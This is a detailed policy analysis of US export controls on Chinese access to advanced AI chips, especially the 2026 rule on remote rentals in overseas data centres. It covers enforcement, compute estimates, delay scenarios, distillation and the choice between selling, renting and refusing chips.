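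Some companies dropped deals before BIS had punished anyone. ChinaTalk reports that in early November the American cloud company Oracle called off a deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, after US officials objected. After the rule came out, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

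The threat is much weaker against a company set up to buy one batch of chips for one customer. If an H100 costs $30,000, renting it out at $2 an hour covers the price in under two years, not counting electricity and other costs. The owners can run the chips for a few more years, close the company and start another under a new name. BIS has to stop such a buyer before delivery, which again depends on knowing who is behind it.

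### Political will, law or resources

Critics think the Commerce Department could have restricted Megaspeed sooner and chose not to. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the department had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, also asked why the listing took so long.

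BIS listed Megaspeed seventeen months after the inspection. The delay is hard to blame on the law, because BIS could already blacklist a company it suspected of diversion and needed no new statute to list Megaspeed. The delay also extended beyond Megaspeed, as BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the day it listed the company. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites earlier reporting that the government had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT.

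President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A criminal investigation can also be a reason to wait if a listing would alert the suspects, but that reason is weaker here because BIS agents had already questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025.

The law was a bigger obstacle to controlling rentals, given BIS's 2009 opinion. But BIS now maintains that chips used mainly by a remote Chinese customer have needed a licence since October 2023. If so, it went three years without making that clear to the industry, and it can't easily blame a gap in the law for any failure to control rentals in that period.

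BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the remote access rule, but they depend on BIS to carry it out. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS normally decides licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, so the Treasury has no regular vote. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule vigorously.

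BIS officials blame the problem on a lack of resources. Peters argues that violators exploit the bureau's small staff by building more complicated international networks. The *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly calls for more officers and better computer systems to deal with shell companies. Congress is partly responsible for the shortage, since it gave BIS $235 million for 2026 after the administration had asked for $303 million.

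The resource argument convincingly explains why BIS hasn't found some companies yet and why licensing is slow. It doesn't explain Megaspeed very well, because BIS had done the resource-intensive part of the work by mid-2025 and adding a name to a list takes little effort. A lack of will was probably the main obstacle in that case, though the decision to send back ByteDance and Alibaba's applications shows that BIS could also refuse large Chinese companies.

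The deadline of 17 February 2027 will help to distinguish between the two explanations. Newspapers have named some data centres with large Chinese customers, such as Indosat's in Jakarta, and BIS can check whether they have licences without sending anyone abroad. If it lets them operate without licences, a staff shortage will be a poor explanation. But even a determined BIS, with 25 officials overseas, could miss a Chinese customer hidden behind two shell companies.

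## How much computing power the controls can reach

Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents of compute outside China, probably between a fifth and a third of all the compute they use. The remote access rule could apply to nearly all the rentals that outsiders know about. How much compute Chinese companies would lose depends on how many licences BIS grants, how many customers avoid detection, and what the rest can find to replace the chips they can no longer rent.

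Nobody publishes the total, so researchers estimate it. They usually count in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory speed, so Nvidia's H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100.

### Why the estimates differ

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria listed known overseas clusters, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for clusters nobody had found. The estimate is the middle result of a simulation that drew values from those ranges many times. The biggest unknown was a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

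Zakaria counted the chips inside China separately: about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made by Chinese companies. Adding the rentals brings the total to 2.8 million, and rented compute makes up 36% of it.

In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's chatbots, recommenders, training runs and other uses need. The match offers only limited reassurance, because his result depends on the assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% or 1.9 million at 30%.

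The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a larger total in October. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, IFP counted a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents across Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud access, of which 1 million were rented. In November, ChinaTalk used a new model and estimated that about a fifth was rented.

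| Estimate | Rented | Total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| IFP, October 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all compute | About 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, fit for frontier training | About 1.2 million | About 3.6 million (implied) | About a third |
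| IFP forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

The amounts of rented compute are similar, and the shares differ mainly because the totals do. Zakaria's count relied largely on purchases up to the end of 2025 and did not list gaming or workstation cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies have bought over a million such cards from Nvidia in 2026, and forecasts up to 3.5 million chips from Chinese designers this year. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share therefore fell from over a third to a fifth without any sign that Chinese companies were renting less.

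ChinaTalk's second November figure leaves out chips of little use for training the most advanced models. Rented chips make up a third of what remains, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones and many are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. This is the better figure for judging the rule's effect on leading developers, though ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

A much higher figure is possible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound is the cloud compute left after subtracting what American AI developers rent. According to the post, the true number is likely to be near the lower bound if press reports are accurate. But press reports miss small deals, and Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking smaller cloud companies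 for chips.

Before the rule, IFP forecast that rentals would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents China would add by the end of 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected slower growth, with overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies doubling to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which explains part of the difference. If IFP's forecast is more accurate, the rule will mainly affect data centres still under construction.

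### Three sites in Johor

Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data on individual large sites. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, at Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest of that compute is at an Oracle site in Batam.

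The real distribution is probably less lopsided, because a customer with a few hundred servers in a shared building is much harder to spot than a whole campus. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* mentions a ByteDance cluster in Norway, and Moonshot has discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. Tencent reportedly leased about 15,000 B200 chips in Japan, although that deal is less well documented. The Tencent lease would amount to about 34,000 H100-equivalents, which is 45 times the rule's threshold but about 3% of the rented total.

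Tencent's cancelled lease from Oracle was much bigger. If the 100,000 chips were B200s or B300s, they would have equalled about 227,000 H100s, nearly a fifth of all the computing power Chinese companies rent. The objections US officials raised with one American company may therefore have had more effect than dozens of licence decisions would.

Most of the known compute is in a few buildings, so BIS could cover it by monitoring only those sites. For the same reason, a few mistaken or lenient decisions could undo most of the rule's effect. These decisions would last, because many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved capacity under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

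### What a month of delay means

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay, which is how much later China reaches a given amount of compute than it would have without the rule. If Chinese companies would have had 5 million H100-equivalents in March but have to wait until June, the delay is three months. The model counts compute installed in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented clusters abroad.

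The most important input is the share of rented compute that the rule stops, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028.

That share depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how much BIS licenses anyway, and how much leaks through hidden customers or ignored rules. As an illustration, suppose the rule covers 95%, BIS licenses 20% of that, and 25% of the remainder leaks:

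0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.57

The rule would then stop 57% of rented compute, causing a delay of about six months. The other rows below also use invented numbers, to show how much the result varies.

| Scenario | Covered | Licensed | Leaked | Stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 95% | 20% | 25% | 57% | About 6 months |
| BIS licenses half | 95% | 50% | 25% | 36% | About 4 months |
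| Broad recommender exemption | 60% | 20% | 25% | 36% | About 4 months |
| Broad exemption, half licensed, half leaked | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | Under 2 months |

A rough check gives a similar answer for the first example. If rentals are a third of the compute fit for frontier training, stopping 57% of them removes 19% of that compute. IFP forecasts that China's total compute will grow about 1.9-fold in a year. At that rate, replacing the lost compute would take about four months (12 × log(1/0.81) ÷ log 1.9). The delay would be longer by 2028 if, as IFP expected, rentals would otherwise have grown faster than the rest of China's compute.

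Some of this delay might have happened without the BIS rule, because Nvidia has its own limit on cloud companies that rent mostly to Chinese customers, which would have slowed the growth of Chinese rentals if enforced. The limit applies worldwide but only to new deals, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Tom's Hardware. One Singapore-based group said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

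### How much of it could be recommenders

The exemption for commercial recommender systems could matter most at DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this customer is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok but also develops chatbots and other generative models that wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

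Corvino's demand estimate helps test how much compute a company could honestly claim to use for recommenders. Corvino estimated that all the recommenders of China's big video and shopping apps need about 30,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. At the 55% utilisation Corvino assumed for such chips, that takes about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 5% of the compute Chinese companies rent. The true need could be several times higher, because the estimate excludes TikTok's users outside China and recommenders are growing. Even so, a claim that most of the compute in DayOne's two Johor sites is used only to rank videos would be hard to believe.

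If BIS accepts such claims without comparing them with the customer's likely needs, the third row of the table is a fairly realistic outcome.

### Filling a gap of 680,000 chips

Stopping 57% of 1.2 million H100-equivalents would take away about 680,000. Chinese companies would look for replacements, and some possible sources are large enough to matter.

Chinese companies could rent in the United States, where the rule doesn't apply. A gap of 680,000 H100s corresponds to about 1 gigawatt of power, and ChinaTalk expects American data centres to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. But most of that capacity already has customers, and according to 80,000 Hours, Amazon says it will be short of computing power this year and next. An American provider that rented a huge cluster to ByteDance would also attract attention in Washington, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify that the rule covers chips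 in the United States. Renting there could probably replace some smaller rentals but not the Johor campuses.

#### Legal imports

Legal imports could fill the whole gap, because BIS has approved almost 880,000 chips for China, most of them about as fast as the H100. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones for roughly 50% more money.

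The Chinese government has been the main obstacle to Chinese companies buying H200s. It told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, and US officials said in July that shipments had been "trivial", as The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* reports. If losing access to rented chips hurts enough, the government may allow the purchases. BIS would then have pushed Chinese developers from renting chips, which the United States could cut off later, to owning chips that it couldn't.

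Nvidia's workstation cards, which fall just under the export limits, are a weaker alternative. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of one model, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. But the cards they have bought so far are mostly suited to simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before a better chip generates the answer.

#### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is based on cases in indictments and press investigations. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

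Smugglers would need about two years to fill the gap at the rate Zakaria estimated for 2025, about 312,000 H100-equivalents a year. They might work faster now because the rewards have grown. B300 hardware that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October. Nvidia's shorter list of approved Asian buyers had encouraged Chinese companies to lease chips instead of smuggling them, but the remote access rule encourages smuggling.

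Governments can close this route too. When Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Smuggled chips are also harder to use in large clusters, since Nvidia won't repair them.

#### Chinese chips and more efficient training

Chinese-made chips are already in the totals above, so they can replace rented ones only if factories make more than they would have made anyway, which they can't do quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As memory production grows, Epoch AI expects the chips themselves to become the limit, and to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

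Demand for Chinese chips is rising. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese companies expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Export controls probably do direct more money to China's own chip industry, in line with the usual argument that they speed up its growth, but extra orders don't increase the supply of memory in the short run.

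Better training methods let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips. Chan, in testimony to a House committee, describes model efficiency as one of the races China is running, partly because its companies lack compute and capital. However, American developers can use efficient methods too, and they have more chips to use them on. Efficiency therefore helps a Chinese company reach a given level of capability sooner but does less to help it catch up with American developers.

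### From compute to model capability

A six-month compute delay doesn't necessarily delay Chinese models by six months. Performance rises slowly with compute, so each further improvement takes several times as much, and models also depend on other inputs.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes an IFP estimate, based on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would by itself give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If China's compute grows 1.9-fold a year, a six-month delay sets it back by slightly less than half a doubling, or roughly a month and a half of model capability.

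This figure could easily be too low, because it treats all compute as equally useful, whereas rented clusters contain some of the best chips Chinese developers can get. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, which could only have got the chips by renting or smuggling them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes a White House claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. Large training runs abroad now look feasible despite slow connections to China, because the chips need fast links to each other much more than to the developer. In April, Zakaria had thought the slow connections would prevent such runs.

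#### Learning from American models

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the compute gap suggests. Epoch AI found that they had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. IFP puts the current gap at about 6.5 months. It estimates that the difference in compute alone would produce a gap twice as long, and attributes the reduction to distillation. On the same conversion, 6.5 months equals two doublings of compute, so distillation has helped Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would.

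In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 answers from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. American developers spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, and a distiller gets much of the benefit without repeating the work. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

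Analysts disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan thinks distillation doesn't fully explain that progress, and China has many of the world's best AI researchers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the word "drafting" instead, after cyclists who ride behind a leader, because Chinese developers also copy published methods, buy similar training data and avoid American companies' failed experiments. It estimates that without drafting, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

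If those estimates are about right, stopping distillation would widen the gap several times more than a six-month compute delay would. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%, though it warns that they may not last. The two policies also reinforce each other, because a company that can't copy needs chips to do more of its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic argues that closing both routes could secure a commanding American lead by 2028, but it has an obvious commercial interest in that forecast.

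There are early signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region have spare capacity. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months if limits on distillation also work. These reports came within weeks of the rule, when Nvidia was also cutting supply, so they can't show how much of the effect was due to BIS.

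#### Serving users

Compute limits how many people can use a model much more directly than it limits how good the model is. A developer with 19% fewer chips can answer about 19% fewer questions, unless it makes its models more efficient. The companies renting in Johor are also trying to sell AI services around the world, and the rule's threshold is low enough to cover large clusters that only run finished models. Chinese companies could therefore lose customers and revenue in a shortage before it affects their benchmark scores.

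The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing power manufacturers need, so China can keep collecting valuable industrial data without the newest hardware.

### Military use

The effect on China's armed forces is even harder to estimate, and probably smaller. Corvino allotted about 45,000 H100-equivalents, running continuously, to surveillance, military-related and industrial AI combined, and called this the least certain number in the analysis. At 55% utilisation, that work would take about 82,000 chips, less than 5% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria thought China held at home. The government can give the military priority access to those chips, and the military has good reasons not to send classified data to rented servers in Malaysia.

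Losing rented computing power could still affect the army indirectly. If commercial developers have fewer chips, the government has to choose between their needs and its own. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven Chinese organisations with state links that have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds, so some state work evidently depends on outside computing power.

Armed forces can also adapt commercial models, and Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download. A joint US and British assessment placed that model about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. A rule that slows commercial developers by a month or two would delay the best model available to China's army by about as much. Such a rule would do little to stop the army from using models it already has, because published models can run on chips inside China.

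## Selling, renting or refusing access

The United States can let Chinese companies buy its advanced AI chips, let them rent the chips under supervision, or refuse both. These policies differ most in what the US government can still do later if relations with China worsen or Chinese models prove more dangerous than it expected.

A cluster of 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could complete 10^26 operations in about two months. A Chinese company that bought the chips and used them for five years could do about 30 training runs of that size. If it rented them and lost access after a year, it could do six, and it would keep the resulting models.

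| | Sale | Supervised rental | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips | The Chinese company | A provider outside China | Other customers |
| Can the US government end the Chinese company's use? | No | Yes, through the provider | There is nothing to end |
| What it can learn | Mostly what the buyer reports | Number of chips, hours of use, perhaps the type of work | Little beyond what developers publish |
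| What it can still threaten or offer | To withhold newer chips | To end access or withhold newer chips | To relax the ban |

### Holding a cutoff in reserve

Tan suggested in May 2026 that the US government might have had a strategic reason for leaving chip rental unregulated. It could cut off access quickly if China's AI became more threatening, but it could do so only once. Acting early would give up that leverage for a small gain. Waiting would also make a cutoff hurt more, as Chinese developers came to rely on rented chips.

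But a cutoff is quick only if the provider cooperates. A Singaporean provider with a seven-year contract could lose much of its income by closing a large account, and BIS can put pressure on it mainly by restricting its supply of future chips. A cutoff can also come too late. It stops the customer from using those chips to train its next model or serve users, but the customer has already downloaded the model that caused the alarm.

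The US government might also learn from rentals what Chinese developers are doing. Providers' billing records could give some warning of a new model. Learning how a developer trained the model, or for what purpose, would require reading the customer's data. Providers generally say they don't do this, and encryption can prevent it. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question. It is probably low for most current rentals, because the surveillance law that Tan cites covers US cloud providers, and Chinese companies often rent from non-US ones.

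Rental revenue is large. Tan values Tencent's deal for 15,000 chips in Japan at $1.2 billion. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. As long as other customers are waiting, refusing a Chinese tenant mainly changes who uses the hardware.

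A threat also loses credibility if the US government never carries it out. Chinese customers signed long rental contracts, which suggests they didn't expect a cutoff soon. Tan adds that access to rented chips made the Chinese government feel less dependent on buying American ones, so US offers to license sales were less useful in negotiations.

A government may be able to use a restriction more than once. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China responded with broad limits on rare earth exports, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year. The United States could still restore its rule, but it gained little from the exchange beyond the suspension of China's limits. Cutting off access to rented chips would be harder to undo, because Chinese companies would keep whatever they had built to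 replace them.

### Banning the sale but allowing the use

Supporters of refusal argue that if a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, the company shouldn't be able to rent it either. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a similar justification for the remote access rule, which is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

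Whether a government can consistently ban chip sales but allow rental depends on the ban's purpose. Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, still require physical access to chips. The policy is therefore consistent if the aim is to keep chips out of weapons. It is inconsistent if the aim is to slow the training of advanced models, because developers can train them just as well on rented chips as on chips they own.

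The size of the rentals makes training the more serious concern. Rented clusters supply about a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for frontier training. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta were far too few to train a new frontier model, but the largest sites in Johor are many times bigger.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for blocking China's access to compute through foreign data centres as well as through smuggling. It cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. It also predicts that a chip shortage would make distillation harder, because a company copying another's model still needs compute to train on that model's answers. This last point is sound, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation harder.

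#### Self-supply and retaliation

Refusal gives Chinese companies more reason to buy chips made in China, but those are already scarce. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model and received 16,000. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine. A lasting American ban would make it safer to invest in Chinese chip factories, since their customers couldn't switch back to Nvidia.

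Selling chips may not slow this investment. Anthropic cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would hold back China's efforts to become self-sufficient. The Chinese government can also protect its chipmakers by limiting imports, as it has done with the H200.

Retaliation could do damage much sooner. According to Tan, China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the US defence industry depends. China threatened countermeasures after the November rule, but it also has reason to preserve a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027 according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Licensing is somewhat less risky than a ban, because BIS can ease a dispute by granting a few licences without rewriting the rule.

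### What the H200 rule allows

The January 2026 rule on sales to China lets Chinese companies buy chips that the November rule may stop them from renting, so US policy may be inconsistent. BIS reviews applications to sell a chip there case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200 does not.

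The Bureau of Industry and Security attached further conditions:

- **Volume:** the total TPP of a product sold to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received since the product went on sale.
- **Supply:** sales to China can't delay American orders or take factory capacity that American customers need.
- **Testing:** an independent US laboratory has to check a sample from every shipment. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so chips made in Taiwan must go there first.
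- **Users:** the chips can't be for military or weapons use, and the buyer has to screen remote users for the same purposes.
- **Models:** a buyer that rents out the chips can't let model weights trained on them go to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

Read literally, the licence condition on model weights would prevent a developer using a Chinese cloud from publishing an open model trained on these chips, because the people who downloaded it wouldn't be named in the licence. BIS would find the condition very hard to enforce inside China, where its main sanction is to refuse the next sale. It has published no comparable condition for rentals abroad.

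The volume cap is easier to check, but it doesn't limit China's total compute. Chinese companies can buy up to half as many H200s as American customers have received, so if American customers had received 1.2 million, the cap would be 600,000. It would stop rising once American customers moved entirely to newer chips, but each additional product that BIS allowed would have its own cap. CNA reports that President Trump has suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Under the same formula, Chinese companies could then buy up to half as many of each Blackwell model as American customers had received.

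#### Deliveries so far

Chinese companies have received far fewer chips than the 879,000 that BIS approved. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived by mid-May. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 over the summer. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. That would be about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without explaining why.

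The Chinese government is responsible for much of the shortfall. Its planning agency approves each purchase. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, the agency wants most of each company's allowance kept in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in November. They would need 750 megawatts, at 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, while all of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581 megawatts.

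US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so BIS may have no further decision to make before those chips enter the mainland. If the Chinese government lets them in, Chinese developers will gain compute equal to about half of what they now rent abroad, and BIS won't be able to take it back.

### Selling one chip while restricting the rental of others

The table shows how BIS treats a Chinese company that wants 1,000 chips, assuming it isn't on a blacklist and the recommender exemption doesn't apply.

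| Arrangement | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Owning them in China | Case by case, with published conditions | Presumed refusal |
| Owning them in Malaysia | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |
| Renting them in Malaysia | Case by case, with no published factors | Case by case, with no published factors |
| Renting them in the United States | No licence needed | No licence needed |

BIS has written detailed terms for selling the H200 and none for renting it, although the US government would favour renting if it mainly wanted to be able to withdraw access. BIS also presumes refusal when a Chinese company applies to own H200s in Malaysia, where US officials would have a better chance of inspecting them than in China. As a result, Chinese companies can realistically buy the chip only in China, where the Chinese government's import limits apply. If BIS had approved ByteDance and Alibaba's applications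 for their own sites in South-East Asia, those limits would not have kept the chips out. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the sites would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies already rent.

The policy makes most sense as a limit on chip quality. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials hoped to slow China's move to its own chips by selling it the older H200, and to protect the American lead by withholding Blackwell. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends the policy, saying that the H200 is the best chip China can buy and that remote access "has been curtailed". Limiting the performance of chips sold to China would achieve little if Chinese companies could rent unlimited Blackwells. Restricting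 rentals should also make an H200 licence more valuable to a Chinese buyer, and so more useful to American negotiators.

This defence justifies restricting Blackwell rentals, but not treating H200 rentals more cautiously than H200 sales. The November threshold adds up TPP regardless of chip generation. Rentals, like sales, might also slow Chinese self-supply, since a developer that rents Nvidia chips has less need for Huawei's. BIS could make the two rules consistent by generally approving licences for H200 rentals and refusing most for Blackwell rentals, but it hasn't said it will. The mismatch may simply reflect the split between the Commerce Department, which had been more willing to permit sales, and the agencies behind the rental rule.

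### Supervised rental

One compromise would allow Chinese companies to rent only from data centres in the United States or allied countries. American investigators and courts can deal directly with a provider in Virginia, and would probably get more help in Japan than in a country with weaker export controls. Current law requires no licence for rentals in the United States, so the November rule gives Chinese companies a reason to move their rentals there but sets no conditions on those rentals. Many might stay away anyway to avoid US surveillance.

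Another option would permit rentals below a certain amount of compute. The November rule already does this, but Tan suggests raising the threshold so that BIS examines applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. If that meant clusters able to complete 10^26 operations in six months, the threshold would be about 16,000 H100s, or 21 times the present one. INF Tech's chips, equal to about 5,200 H100s in TPP, would need no licence. BIS would have far fewer applications to judge, but Chinese companies could run popular chatbots on clusters below the threshold, and could still split a large training run among several providers. BIS would also have to lower the threshold as developers learned to train equally good models with less compute.

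Allowing only stated uses is the weakest of these options by itself, because a provider can't measure a customer's purpose. It would work better with a limit based on what the stated use requires. For example, a company that says it needs chips to recommend videos could rent only about as many as that takes.

A licence could combine these limits. BIS might name the customer, fix the number and model of the chips, restrict who receives the trained weights, and require renewal every six months. If BIS renewed some licences and ended others, withdrawing access would be an ordinary decision that it could make more than once. But lenders finance data centres based on contracts that last years, and few would rely on income that BIS could end in six months.

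The November rule appears to let BIS issue licences of this kind, but providers don't yet know what BIS will accept. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive complaining during the 90-day period that "no one knows how to apply". If BIS doesn't publish terms soon, providers' safest course will be to drop their large Chinese customers before the February deadline, and the licensing rule will have much the same effect as a ban.

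## Costs for chip makers, cloud providers and their customers

When a cloud provider drops a large Chinese customer, Nvidia can sell its next chips to another buyer, but the owner of a half-empty data centre in Johor can't move the building. Companies that oppose the controls usually describe both kinds of loss as a threat to innovation. They say that lost sales leave less money for research, compliance costs too much for small firms, construction stalls while companies wait for licences, and unclear rules deter investors. The evidence on delay is fairly good, but the claim about research is much weaker, at least for Nvidia.

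### What companies said, and what they stood to lose

On the day the government announced the AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" in a blog post and said it "would do nothing to enhance US security", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, complained of "extreme regulatory overreach", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions*. Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia made the chips that the rule would have limited, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* notes that the limits could have obstructed Oracle's expansion in Malaysia.

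By May 2025, under a new administration, BIS agreed with the rule's critics, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one. The replacement took 18 months and is 132 pages long by the National Law Review's count. Nvidia had complained that the original was 200 pages or more.

Nvidia also lobbied against the remote access rule, arguing that such limits would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). But on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Colette Kress told investors that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong", as CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang* reports. Both statements could be true, since the lobbying may have been about the longer run. Kress's statement is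 probably the better guide to next year's sales, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its prospects, while exaggerating to officials carries much less risk.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, takes a milder line in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024). It accepts that national security requires targeted controls but asks BIS to weigh the harm from complexity and uncertainty. It also wants the government to open markets in other countries to make up for lost sales in China. The AI Diffusion Rule would instead have limited sales to many of those countries.

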